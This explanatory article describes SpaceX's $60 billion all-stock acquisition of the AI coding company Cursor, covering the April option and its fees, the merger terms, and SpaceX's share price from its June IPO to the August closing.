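# How SpaceX paid for Cursor: the $60 billion all-stock deal and SpaceX's share price after its IPO

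## The two companies and the deal in outline

SpaceX, the rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk runs, bought the AI coding company Cursor in 2026 at a value of $60 billion. It paid in new SpaceX shares. The companies signed a binding merger agreement on June 16, and SpaceX issued the shares on August 14, when the merger took effect. The agreement set the value in dollars and left the number of shares open until August, when a formula based on SpaceX's latest share prices settled it. Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million shares, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, a Chinese news item on the closing. (Dividing $60 billion by that number gives too high a share price, because the $60 billion also covers stock awards that Cursor's staff held.)

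By June 16, SpaceX had signed a binding deal to buy Cursor, but the merger was still to come, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Some accounts wrongly place the whole purchase in June. *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), a dpa story carried by Newswav, reported that SpaceX completed the takeover on June 16, though it also correctly gave the third quarter as the expected closing date.

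For the next 59 days, SpaceX had not yet issued the shares it owed, and Cursor's owners still owned Cursor. Cursor kept making acquisitions during this time. On August 13, the day before the closing, it announced that another company, Firetiger, had joined it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The delay mattered because the number of shares SpaceX had to hand over depended on its share price in August, not June.

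### Cursor

Cursor is a product and the everyday name of the San Francisco company that makes it. The company's legal name, Anysphere, Inc., appears mostly in contracts and filings. The company was founded in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Truell, was 25 when the companies signed the deal.

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code, with a built-in AI assistant. According to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026), the first version was a fork of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor: a separate product built on a copy of its published source code, with AI features at the centre. GitHub Copilot had pioneered AI autocomplete for programmers in 2021, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026). Cursor's assistant followed in 2023 and at first completed the next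 few lines of code. Later versions work as agents, so a developer can hand over a whole task and review the result.

Cursor relied mostly on language models made by other companies. Users could choose among models from several makers, which PitchBook cites as one reason for Cursor's popularity. But two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also sold their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, to the same developers. *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60B*, a press article on the April option, lists ending Cursor's dependence on those two companies as one of the deal's benefits for Cursor.

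Cursor had started working on the problem before SpaceX got involved. In late 2025 it released Composer, its first agentic coding model. For the next version, Composer 1.5, it scaled up reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks) more than twentyfold. For Composer 2 it added continued pretraining, a further round of learning from large amounts of data.

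Cursor was valued at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, and by April 2026 it was reportedly in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX's price of $60 billion was about double the 2025 valuation, but only a fifth higher than the one discussed in those talks.

### SpaceX

Space Exploration Technologies Corp., founded in 2002, is best known for its Falcon rockets and for Starlink, a satellite internet service with about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Its AI business is newer. On February 2, 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, another of Musk's companies, which develops the Grok family of language models. With xAI came the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025, and the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. (SpaceX has since renamed the AI business SpaceXAI. Sources from the spring write xAI and sources from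 August write SpaceXAI, and they mean the same thing.)

The AI business was the smallest of SpaceX's three businesses by revenue and by far the most expensive. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports AI revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, out of $18.7 billion for the whole company. That year the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion, more than rockets and satellites combined. The company as a whole made a net loss of $4.9 billion. It could not easily have paid $60 billion in cash from its own operations, because that is more than three times its revenue for the year.

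### Why each wanted the other

When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX in April, it wrote that it had wanted to push its model training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It said each increase in computing power had made Composer noticeably better.

SpaceX could offer computing capacity that few others could match. It claimed that Colossus had the power of a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In May it also agreed to rent about 325,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) to Anthropic, one of Cursor's main rivals, for $1.25 billion a month.

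SpaceX lacked customers for its AI among businesses and programmers. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes limited business adoption at the former xAI and a series of job cuts and restructurings. Cursor had a coding product that developers already used, and the data from that use. In its prospectus, SpaceX listed developers' prompts, the rounds of correction that follow, and developers' decisions about how to structure software. It expected this data to improve the training of Grok. Code is useful for training because a computer can often check whether it works, which gives the model a clear signal of success or failure.

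The two companies already had ties. Two of Cursor's senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had left for xAI in February. Shortly before the option became public, there were reports that Cursor would rent tens of thousands of xAI's chips to train its latest model.

These reasons come largely from the companies themselves, and a prospectus is written to sell shares. PitchBook's analysts were more reserved. They saw the purchase as a bet that computing power was holding Cursor back, and said its success depended on whether Cursor could use Colossus to train a coding model as good as those behind Codex and Claude Code. The companies had made some progress by the closing. In June SpaceX announced that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months (The National, 2026). In its August announcement Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released that same week, as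 an early look at what the two could build together. The release is evidence that the teams were working together, but judging whether their model was as good as its rivals would require a direct comparison.

### An IPO, a merger paid in shares, and an option

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Until then, its shares trade privately and infrequently, with no daily public price. Afterwards they trade on an exchange and have a market price every trading day. Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a prospectus, a long account of its business, finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator.

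SpaceX sold Class A shares in its IPO at $135 each (the Offer price). The sale raised $86.2 billion, a record for any IPO, according to a Fortune (2026) article published on the day of the merger agreement. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX and carry one vote each. Cursor's owners later received Class A shares too. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds most of them. He had 85.1% of the votes before the IPO, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

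In a merger paid in shares, the buyer creates new shares and gives them to the owners of the company it is buying in exchange for their existing shares. That company becomes a subsidiary of the buyer. The buyer spends no cash on the purchase price, but its existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of the combined company.

Suppose a company has 900 shares trading at $10 each, so it is worth $9,000. It agrees to buy a smaller company for $1,000 and pay in shares, which means creating 100 new ones. There are now 1,000 shares. The sellers own 10% of them, and the original shareholders' stake has dropped from 100% to 90%. This drop is called dilution. Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. If the smaller company is worth $1,000, the combined company is worth $10,000 and each share is still worth $10.

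Now suppose that the $1,000 stays fixed but the buyer's share price changes before the closing:

| Buyer's share price at closing | New shares needed | Sellers' part of the combined company |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 | about 18% |
| $10 | 100 | 10% |
| $20 | 50 | about 5% |

The sellers receive shares worth $1,000 in every row, but the fraction of itself that the buyer gives away changes. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had the same basic design, with $60 billion in place of the $1,000. One commentator in Fortune noted that SpaceX could now buy a company of this size without using cash, debt or the money from its IPO, and that a rising share price would make the purchase feel cheaper. Paying in cash would have used about 70% of what the IPO had just raised.

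A private company can also pay in shares, but the buyer and seller have to agree on what the shares are worth. Once SpaceX had gone public, they could use the market price.

An option to buy a company gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy on agreed terms, and commits the owners to sell if the holder uses it. The holder normally pays for this right. SpaceX's Call option let it buy Cursor for $60 billion, and if it chose not to, it owed Cursor $10 billion (the $10 billion alternative). Until SpaceX used the option, the agreement gave it no stake in Cursor.

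### The dates

Six dates in 2026 mark the course of the deal, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

- April 19: SpaceX obtains the Call option. This is the least firm of the six. In its prospectus SpaceX gives only the month, and the news coverage starts two days later.
- April 21: SpaceX announces the option in a post on X. Reuters reported the announcement that Tuesday. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) carries the date April 22, but the time on it is 12:33 a.m. UTC, which was still the evening of April 21 in the United States.
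- May 20: SpaceX's prospectus becomes public, as Axios reported that day. SpaceX had filed a confidential version on April 1, and it filed an amended one, with a passage on the Cursor option, on June 1.
- June 12: SpaceX's shares begin trading, earlier than the late June that press reports had led investors to expect. The date follows from two independent counts. A commentator in Fortune placed the merger agreement four days after the listing, and IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) placed it two trading days after. June 16 was a Tuesday, so with the weekend in between both lead back to Friday, June 12.
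- June 16: signing. SpaceX exercises the option and enters into the merger agreement. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed company files with the SEC after an important event, reached the regulator at 6:30 that morning. One of its headings is "Unregistered Sales of Equity Securities", which can look like proof that SpaceX issued the shares that day. Companies have to use that heading as soon as they have bound themselves to issue shares, even when the deal still has conditions to meet.
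- August 14: closing. The merger takes effect, according to the regulatory filing that Advisor Perspectives cites. Anysphere becomes a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, as Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reported the same day, and Cursor's former shareholders become shareholders of SpaceX.

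## The April option: buy for $60 billion or pay $10 billion

SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts on Sunday, April 19, 2026. The Call Option Agreement gave SpaceX an exclusive right to buy Cursor. The Compute Agreement covered the companies' joint work using SpaceX's computing capacity. The $10 billion that SpaceX would owe if it didn't buy Cursor was split between the two contracts.

### What the companies agreed

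The merger agreement of June 16, an exhibit to SpaceX's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), gives the exact day in its opening history of the deal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 3 version of the prospectus, sets out the main terms.

If SpaceX exercised the option after its IPO, it would pay in Class A shares, at an implied equity value of $60.0 billion for Cursor. The option was exclusive, so Cursor could not agree to sell itself to another buyer in the meantime.

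A company's managers can't sell it without its shareholders' approval, so SpaceX also needed to be able to count on their votes. Cursor's board had consented by the time the option was signed. Cursor then had to use its "reasonable best efforts" to collect written consents from the holders of most of the common stock belonging to key people who still worked there, and from the holders of most of the preferred stock, the class of share that startups usually sell to investors. Cursor's shareholders already had a voting agreement with a drag-along clause, which requires the other shareholders to go along with a sale once the majorities named in the agreement approve it.

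The companies also seem to have worked out much of the merger agreement in April. Its list of exceptions to Cursor's assurances about its business has the same date as the option, and several of those assurances had to be true both then and at closing. A sample calculation of a Cursor share's value uses April 10 as the closing date, nine days before the companies signed the option. SpaceX had also looked through Cursor's documents by the time of the signing. Under the agreement, a document counts as disclosed only if Cursor emailed it to SpaceX or put it in an online data room at least 12 hours before the companies signed the option.

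Under the Compute Agreement, SpaceX supplied computing capacity from its GPU clusters. It did not state the number of chips in the prospectus summary. The two companies would also work to improve existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones together. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes this half of the deal as a partnership to speed up model training.

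SpaceX expected Cursor to provide data on how developers work and a new outlet for its own models, which it could build into a tool that programmers already had open all day. It also expected steady demand for inference, the computing that a model needs each time someone uses it. Constant use of a coding assistant keeps a data centre busy long after training has ended.

### What SpaceX announced on April 21

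In its post on X, SpaceX wrote that the companies were "now working closely together" on AI for coding and other knowledge work, Quartz (2026) reported. SpaceX added that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, called the partnership "a meaningful step" in his own post.

The post came out shortly before a New York Times report that presented the deal as a completed acquisition, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. The post was 72 words long, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), which noted that SpaceX had not said whether the agreement was binding or whether others could still bid. The merger agreement later showed that the option was exclusive and binding on Cursor.

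Reports differ on how long SpaceX had to decide. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the limit, as did The Next Web. Index.vn described a 12-month option, which would have run into April 2027. The end of 2026 fits better with SpaceX's announcement, which scheduled either the purchase or the payment for "later this year", in Bloomberg's wording. The difference didn't matter because SpaceX used the option within two months.

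### What the $10 billion consisted of

The $10 billion alternative was two fees, one under each contract:

- a termination fee of $1.5 billion under the Call Option Agreement;
- a deferred services fee of $8.5 billion under the Compute Agreement.

SpaceX would owe both fees if it terminated the option agreement, or if Cursor terminated it because SpaceX had committed a material breach and failed to fix it after notice. In the prospectus summary, SpaceX did not separately mention letting the option expire. But it described its choice as buying Cursor or paying a fee, and the April announcement had the same either-or form, so SpaceX probably could not have avoided paying by letting the option expire.

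The fees were payable in Class A shares if they fell due before SpaceX completed its IPO, and in cash after that. Once it was listed, SpaceX could therefore buy Cursor without using cash for the purchase price, but would owe $10 billion in cash if it didn't buy the company.

The $8.5 billion services fee went from SpaceX to Cursor. It probably paid for Cursor's part in the joint work, with "deferred" meaning that SpaceX did not have to pay as the work went along. The fee was not rent for SpaceX's chips, because Cursor would have paid rent to SpaceX, as Anthropic does for computing capacity.

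Press accounts of what cancelling would cost SpaceX seem to conflict because some include only one of the two fees. Garfinkle (2026), in *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*, reported that Cursor would get $1.5 billion if the deal fell through. Two weeks later, Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, put the cost of cancelling at $10 billion in breakup and service fees. Both figures are in the prospectus. The $1.5 billion is only the termination fee, and the service fee accounts for the other $8.5 billion.

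Under the terms in the prospectus, neither fee was due at signing, and neither was due if SpaceX bought the company. Treating the $10 billion as already paid is a more serious mistake. Index.vn reported that SpaceX agreed to pay $10 billion "upfront" and that Cursor would keep it if no purchase followed. The Next Web was more ambiguous, writing that SpaceX could walk away "having paid" $10 billion.

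The mistake is understandable, because the holder of an ordinary option pays a premium at the start and doesn't get it back. If SpaceX had paid Cursor's owners a $10 billion premium for the right to buy at $60 billion, a completed purchase would have cost $70 billion instead of the $60 billion it cost under the actual terms.

*A $10 Billion Call Option* (Tunguz, 2026) also treats the $10 billion as the price of the option, which is partly right. If SpaceX chose not to buy Cursor, it had to pay $10 billion. So in effect it committed that much on April 19 and could later decide whether to spend another $50 billion to get the company. Economically, that is close to a $10 billion option to buy Cursor for $50 billion, except that SpaceX did not pay the $10 billion upfront.

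### When buying was better than walking away

Because SpaceX would owe $10 billion in fees if it didn't buy Cursor, buying could make sense even if Cursor was worth less to it than $60 billion, as long as it was worth more than $50 billion.

Let V be what owning Cursor was worth to SpaceX, in billions of dollars. V includes everything SpaceX would gain only by buying Cursor: its future profits, better training data for Grok, and preventing a competitor from owning it. V excludes anything SpaceX had already spent or received under the Compute Agreement, since the decision could not change that.

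Buying is worth V − 60 to SpaceX. Walking away is worth −10. So buying is better when

V − 60 > −10, or V > 50.

Suppose SpaceX thought Cursor was worth $55 billion. It would lose $5 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away, so it should buy. If it thought Cursor was worth $45 billion, it would lose $15 billion by buying, so it should pay the $10 billion in fees instead.

This result assumes that SpaceX's shares are worth their market price and that SpaceX owes none of the $10 billion if it buys Cursor. These two assumptions affect the result most. The calculation also ignores legal costs, the work of combining the two companies, and the chance that a regulator blocks the merger after signing, when separate rules on fees applied.

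#### If SpaceX thought its shares were overpriced

SpaceX was going to pay with shares, and its leaders might not have agreed with the market about what those shares were worth. Let k be their own estimate of a share's value divided by its market price. If they thought the shares were worth 80% of the market price, k is 0.8. Handing over shares with a market value of $60 billion then feels like giving up only $48 billion. The $10 billion in cash is still worth $10 billion. Buying is now better when

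V − 60k > −10, or V > 60k − 10.

At k = 0.8, the threshold falls from $50 billion to $38 billion. A company that believes its shares are overpriced has a reason to pay with them, and SpaceX would have had to pay $10 billion in cash if it didn't buy Cursor.

Before the IPO, SpaceX could also have paid the fees in shares. If those shares were priced the same as the shares for a purchase, the discount would apply to both the fees and the purchase, and the threshold would be 60k − 10k, or 50k. The table shows both cases, in billions of dollars.

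| k | SpaceX's own estimate of the shares it would give up | Threshold with fees in cash | Threshold with fees in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 72 | 62 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 26 | 30 |

Paying in shares was expensive, however, if SpaceX's leaders thought the market was undervaluing the company. In that case, shown in the top row, Cursor had to be worth $62 billion to justify the deal.

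The threshold also needs a small correction because Cursor's owners would become SpaceX shareholders. They would bear a little of any loss on the purchase, while SpaceX's existing shareholders would bear the whole cost of the cash fees. If M is SpaceX's market value in billions of dollars, the exact threshold is 60k − 10 − 600/M. In the week of the announcement, SpaceX was preparing to defend a valuation of $1.75 trillion to analysts, according to Reuters' *This week at SpaceX* (2026). At that value, the correction is about $0.3 billion, small enough to ignore.

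Nobody outside SpaceX knows what value of k its leaders had in mind. Tully thought the shares might be "vastly overvalued", but Tully was an outside commentator and gave that opinion before the shares began trading.

#### If part of the $10 billion was due anyway

If SpaceX had to pay some part of the $10 billion, x, whether or not it bought Cursor, walking away would add only 10 − x to what it owed, and the threshold would rise to 60k − (10 − x). If the whole $8.5 billion services fee had been due in either case, SpaceX should have bought Cursor only if it was worth more than $58.5 billion at k = 1, or $46.5 billion at k = 0.8.

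Even then, x should include only money that Cursor had spent or passed on to its owners. If SpaceX paid Cursor $8.5 billion in the summer and Cursor still had it in the bank at closing, SpaceX would get the money back along with the company. The same applies to the mistaken story of an upfront payment. If the $10 billion had gone to Cursor and stayed in its accounts, the threshold would still have been $50 billion.

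Under the prospectus, SpaceX would owe both fees only if the option agreement ended without a purchase. So x was zero, and $50 billion is the right starting point. That is a low threshold for SpaceX, which had already chosen $60 billion as its price. Eight trading days before SpaceX signed, Tully concluded from the fees that the acquisition looked "highly likely".

### The funding round that Cursor gave up

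On Sunday, April 19, CNBC reported that Cursor was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Cursor signed the option the same day. By April 22 it had scrapped the round, according to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE cited.

The valuation in those talks is close to the $50 billion threshold. So if SpaceX thought Cursor was worth at least as much as these investors did, and valued its own shares at the market price, it was already better off buying.

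The $50 billion valuation isn't directly comparable to the $60 billion purchase price. Investors putting in $2 billion at that valuation would have bought about 4% of Cursor, and the $50 billion comes from applying their price per share to all the other shares as well. Investors in such rounds also tend to get preferred stock, which has added value because it often entitles them to be paid before other shareholders if the company is sold for a low price. The talks are evidence of what a few investors might have paid for a small, protected stake, but they don't show that anyone else would have paid $50 billion for the whole company.

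The premium also depends on whether the $50 billion valuation included the $2 billion in new money. If it did not, Cursor would have been worth $52 billion after the investment, and SpaceX's price was about 15% higher rather than 20%.

It is easy to see why Cursor preferred SpaceX's offer. In its April announcement, Cursor had named computing power as the bottleneck, and the Compute Agreement supplied that power directly. If SpaceX did not buy the company, Cursor would receive five times what it had hoped to raise, without selling any shares. That was a large sum for a company that had ended its last financial year with $2.7 billion in cash and $3.1 billion in total assets, according to figures Garfinkle found in SpaceX's prospectus.

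The option also made the round less attractive to new investors. If SpaceX exercised it, anyone who had invested at a $52 billion valuation would have gained at most about 15%, however well Cursor did in the meantime, unless SpaceX's shares rose after the deal closed.

Cursor took on some risk in return. The $2 billion would have arrived soon after the investors signed, but the $10 billion would come only if SpaceX gave up the purchase. If that had happened before SpaceX's IPO, Cursor could have received private-company shares, which are hard to sell. In a passage of the merger agreement written for a similar case, Cursor acknowledges that "there may never be any public market" for the shares it would get as a fee.

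### Why SpaceX waited for its listing

SpaceX signed an option to buy Cursor in April, listed its own shares, and then bought the company. The contracts suggest several advantages to waiting rather than buying in April, though SpaceX has not said which of them was decisive.

The price of SpaceX's own shares matters most. Under the merger agreement, the method for valuing them depended on whether SpaceX had completed its IPO by the day of signing. If it had, the value would be the market price just before closing. If it had not, the value would come from SpaceX's latest quarterly valuation under Section 409A of the US tax code, the kind of appraisal that private companies use to set the price of stock options for staff. An agreement signed in May would therefore have used the appraisal even if the merger closed after the IPO.

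| | Agreement signed, or fees due, before the IPO | After the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX buys Cursor | $60 billion in Class A shares, at the appraised price | $60 billion in Class A shares, at the market price |
| SpaceX walks away | $10 billion in Class A shares | $10 billion in cash |

If the appraisal had valued SpaceX at $100 a share (an invented figure), the company would have needed 600 million shares to pay $60 billion, compared with about 444 million at the offer price of $135. SpaceX had good reason to wait if it expected investors to value it more highly than its appraisers did.

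Cursor's owners also had reasons to prefer the market price, which neither side controls. With an appraisal, they would have had to accept shares at an estimate the buyer had commissioned, without knowing what anyone would pay for them.

Waiting also simplified the IPO. SpaceX could tell investors about Cursor without having bought it. Garfinkle noted that the purchase was not guaranteed but was still a key part of how SpaceX presented its AI business to the market. If SpaceX had signed the merger agreement before the IPO, it would have depended on Cursor to deliver financial statements that met the SEC's Rule 3-05, which covers the accounts of businesses being acquired. The agreement let SpaceX cancel if those statements were late and it was still unlisted. The need for these statements was probably a smaller reason to wait, since SpaceX had already published some of Cursor's financial figures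 in its May prospectus.

The switch from shares to cash, by contrast, gave SpaceX a reason not to wait. Before the IPO, SpaceX could have backed out by paying the $10 billion in shares. Afterwards, it would have had to pay in cash, using almost 12% of the $86.2 billion that the IPO raised. SpaceX could have afforded this, since eight months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate would have covered it. But because waiting meant that backing out would cost more cash, it would have made little sense unless SpaceX already expected to buy.

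SpaceX had until late in the year to decide, but it signed the merger agreement 58 days after getting the option, on the third day of trading in its shares. It had exercised the option slightly earlier; in the merger agreement, SpaceX and Cursor state that this happened before June 16 but don't give the day. Kirkland & Ellis give June 16 as the date SpaceX announced the exercise.

SpaceX could move this quickly because much of the agreement already existed. It also didn't need to wait for its share price to settle before signing, because the deal would use the price just before closing.

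## SpaceX's share price from the IPO to the closing

When the companies signed the merger agreement, SpaceX's shares had been trading for two days and were 43% above the $135 IPO price. Two months later, on the day before the deal closed, they were less than 5% above it, after spending more than three weeks below it in July and August. The last seven trading days, August 5 to 13, mattered most to Cursor's owners because prices on those days set the value of a SpaceX share in the deal.

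### The terms of the IPO

SpaceX sold its shares through underwriters, the banks that find investors for an IPO. Underwriters usually also get the right to sell up to 15% more shares at the same price if demand is strong. The $86.2 billion that Fortune reported fits a sale in which they used this right in full:

| | Shares | Money raised at $135 | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sale | about 556 million | $75.0 billion | 4.2% |
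| Extra allotment | about 83 million | $11.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Total | about 639 million | $86.2 billion | 4.8% |

The split is a calculation that assumes a 15% extra allotment. It makes the original sale a round $75 billion, which suggests the assumption is right. Franco (2026) gave a slightly lower total of $85.7 billion in the TechSpot article *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, possibly because that figure leaves out the underwriters' fees.

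The percentages are based on 13.18 billion SpaceX shares, the number listed in early August on Fund Library's market data page, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX : NSD)*. At $135 a share, the company was worth $1.78 trillion. Franco wrote that the IPO initially valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion, which is also correct if "initially" means at the end of the first day of trading, when the price was $160.95.

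Only investors who got shares in the IPO paid $135. Trading opened at $150 on June 12, and the price never fell below $149.34 that day, according to the daily figures in Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. A percentage increase measured from the IPO price therefore overstates what buyers on the first day of trading had gained.

### Prices from June 12 to August 13

| Date | Closing price | Compared with $135 |
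|---|---|---|
| June 12 (first day of trading) | $160.95 | +19.2% |
| June 15 | $192.50 | +42.6% |
| June 16 (signing) | $201.80 | +49.5% |
| *June 16, highest price during the day* | *$225.64* | *+67.1%* |
| June 17 | $191.82 | +42.1% |
| June 22 | $154.60 | +14.5% |
| July 9 | $152.16 | +12.7% |
| July 16 | $131.11 | −2.9% |
| July 31 | $108.37 | −19.7% |
| August 3 | $114.53 | −15.2% |
| August 4 (results, after trading ended) | $125.33 | −7.2% |
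| August 5 | $108.27 | −19.8% |
| August 6 (first lock-up release) | about $115 | about −15% |
| August 7 | about $127, perhaps more | about −6% |
| August 10 | about $139 | about +3% |
| August 11 | about $133 | about −2% |
| August 12 | $146.15 | +8.3% |
| August 13 | $141.29 | +4.7% |

The June prices come from Investing.com, those from July 9 to August 5 from Fund Library, and the last two from Lincoln (2026), *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Price Down 3.3%*. Lincoln gives $141.29 as the last trade on August 13. The article was published more than an hour after Nasdaq's regular session ended, so that price should be at or very near the closing price.

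The four prices marked "about" are estimates, worked out from reported percentage changes:

- August 6: the shares rose 6% from the previous day's $108.27, according to Roytburg (2026), in *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*.
- August 7: they rose another 11%, according to Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Drops 5% as Argus-Driven Bounce Fades*.
- August 10: Moadel found them down 5% at $131.78 around midday on August 11, which puts the previous close near $139.
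- August 11: they ended below $135 after three days of gains, according to PULSE's *SpaceX Stock Falls Back Below IPO Price, Snaps Three-Day Streak* (2026), a summary of an Investor's Business Daily headline. A headline that Lincoln lists for that week has SpaceX up 10%. If that was the rise to $146.15 on August 12, the August 11 close was about $133.

The estimate for Friday, August 7, is the weakest. It implies that the shares rose another 9% on Monday, August 10, but Moadel, writing on Tuesday, mentioned no such jump and described that day's fall as a reversal of Friday's gain. Friday's close may have been several dollars above $127.

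SpaceX's shares reached their highest price on June 16, the day the deal was signed, and also had their highest close that day. They first closed below the offer price on July 16 and fell to their lowest price, $104.83, sometime before August 5.

### Had the shares risen 56% when the companies signed?

In an article stamped 11:26 on June 16, Franco wrote that SpaceX's shares had risen "more than 56%" since the IPO. A 56% rise from $135 gives $210.60, but the shares never closed that high between the IPO and the closing of the merger. In the two sessions before June 16, they did not trade above $193.00 at any point.

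So the 56% was based on a price during trading on June 16, when the shares ranged from $195.13 to $225.64. By the end of trading, the shares had lost most of their gain since the previous close.

The 56% figure includes part of the rise on June 16, the day of the announcement. The shares had closed up 42.6% on June 15, so they had to gain another 9.4% to be up 56%.

SpaceX's notice of the agreement reached the SEC before Nasdaq opened that day, so the last closing price at the time of signing was $192.50. The shares were up 43% when the companies made the deal and up 49% or 50% at the end of that day. Stan (2026) used the 50% figure on June 17 in *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper*.

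The investor Bill Ackman argued, in a post that Franco quoted, that SpaceX's high valuation made the deal cost "materially less in dilution". That was true at June's share prices, but the agreement valued the shares at August's prices, and by August 13 they were 30% below their June 16 close.

### How investors reacted to the Cursor announcement

The shares opened on June 16 at $200.51, about 4% above the previous close. They rose as much as 17% during the day and closed up 4.8%. There are several reasons not to read that gain as investors' judgment of Cursor.

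Before the IPO, investors could already tell from the prospectus that SpaceX would probably buy Cursor and pay in shares. The main news on June 16 was that SpaceX had gone ahead, and sooner than it had to.

The size of the rise is also hard to explain by the Cursor deal alone. An extra $9.30 on each of 13.18 billion shares added about $123 billion to SpaceX's market value. If the deal was the only cause, investors decided in one day that Cursor, which SpaceX was buying for $60 billion, was worth about $183 billion.

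The 4.8% rise was ordinary for SpaceX. Over the 14 trading days from June 12 to July 2, the median daily change, up or down, was 4.4%. The shares had risen 19.2% on their first day and 19.6% on their second, with no Cursor announcement on either day. On June 17 they fell 5% and closed at $191.82, slightly below their price before the announcement.

The timing within the day is also uncertain. Parameter, a financial news site, reported that the shares were up more than 10% in premarket trading before the Cursor news came out, and only 5.6% after it. If so, the shares initially fell in response to the announcement. Parameter's account is weak evidence because it is loosely worded and doesn't give exact times, though the opening price of $200.51 is consistent with an early gain that had shrunk.

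The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the exchange, fell 1.2% on June 16, according to closing figures from the data site StatMuse. SpaceX did about 6 percentage points better than the wider market that day. The index fell another 1.3% on June 17, but SpaceX fell much more.

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's move with how it normally moves relative to the market, which they estimate from months of earlier prices. SpaceX had only two days of earlier prices, and its shares had risen by almost a fifth on each. The announcement may well have helped the shares on June 16, but we can't reliably say by how much.

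### Few shares to trade in June

SpaceX sold less than 5% of the company in the IPO, and lock-ups kept most other shareholders from selling. FXStreet (2026) put SpaceX's float, the shares free to trade, at about 4% of all its shares, which matches the original sale without the extra allotment.

With a small float, a modest change in demand can move the price a lot. If many investors want shares and few owners can sell, buyers have to bid higher to find a seller. Most of the holders who might have sold at $200, such as long-standing employees, weren't allowed to.

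Trading was frantic. About 522 million shares changed hands on June 12, not far short of the roughly 639 million sold in the whole IPO. Over the first three days the total was 1.1 billion, so the average share sold in the IPO changed hands about 1.7 times. (Many shares changed hands repeatedly, while others stayed with their first buyers.)

Investors had also heard from Musk before SpaceX's shares rose 19.6% on Monday, June 15. Over the weekend, he wrote on X that SpaceX might reach about $1 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, according to Parameter. The Nasdaq Composite rose 3.1% that Monday, which accounts for at most a small part of SpaceX's gain.

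The small float can also make falls steeper, because even a few sellers may have trouble finding buyers near the last price. On June 22 the shares dropped 16.4%, the largest one-day fall of the period. KGI Securities, a brokerage, cut its rating of the shares from "outperform" to "hold" that day. One brokerage's downgrade is unlikely to explain a fall that large, and FXStreet, reporting on the sell-off, noted that insiders would soon be able to sell shares.

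Funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index, regardless of the price or anyone's opinion of the company. Roytburg notes that SpaceX's shares slipped below the Offer price despite this forced buying, which may have slowed the decline.

### The lock-up releases

SpaceX's existing shareholders were due to become free to sell in stages. FXStreet set out the calendar in June:

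- About 20% of insiders' shares would come free after SpaceX published its first quarterly results as a listed company.
- Another 10% would follow if the share price was above $175.
- A further 7% would come free on August 21, and 7% more on September 10.

FXStreet expected the first release in mid-August, but it came on August 6, two days after the results. The shares had closed at $108.27 the day before, far too low to trigger the extra 10%. The August 21 and September 10 releases fell after the merger closed. (Cursor's owners had separate lock-ups on the shares they received.)

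Reports disagree about the size of the first release. Roytburg described it as nearly a billion shares, "about 20% of the company", and said that it more than doubled the float. The share count is consistent with that increase, since adding nearly a billion shares to the float of 639 million makes it about two and a half times as large. But nearly a billion shares is only about 7% of SpaceX. 20% would be 2.6 billion shares, which would make the float about five times as large. The 20% probably refers to the shares covered by this release schedule.

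FXStreet's forecast that the float would reach about 44% of the company by September looks too high for the same reason. If 20% of the shares on the schedule is just under a billion shares, each 7% release would add about a third of a billion to the float. The float would then be less than 18% of the company in mid-September, unless other releases were also due.

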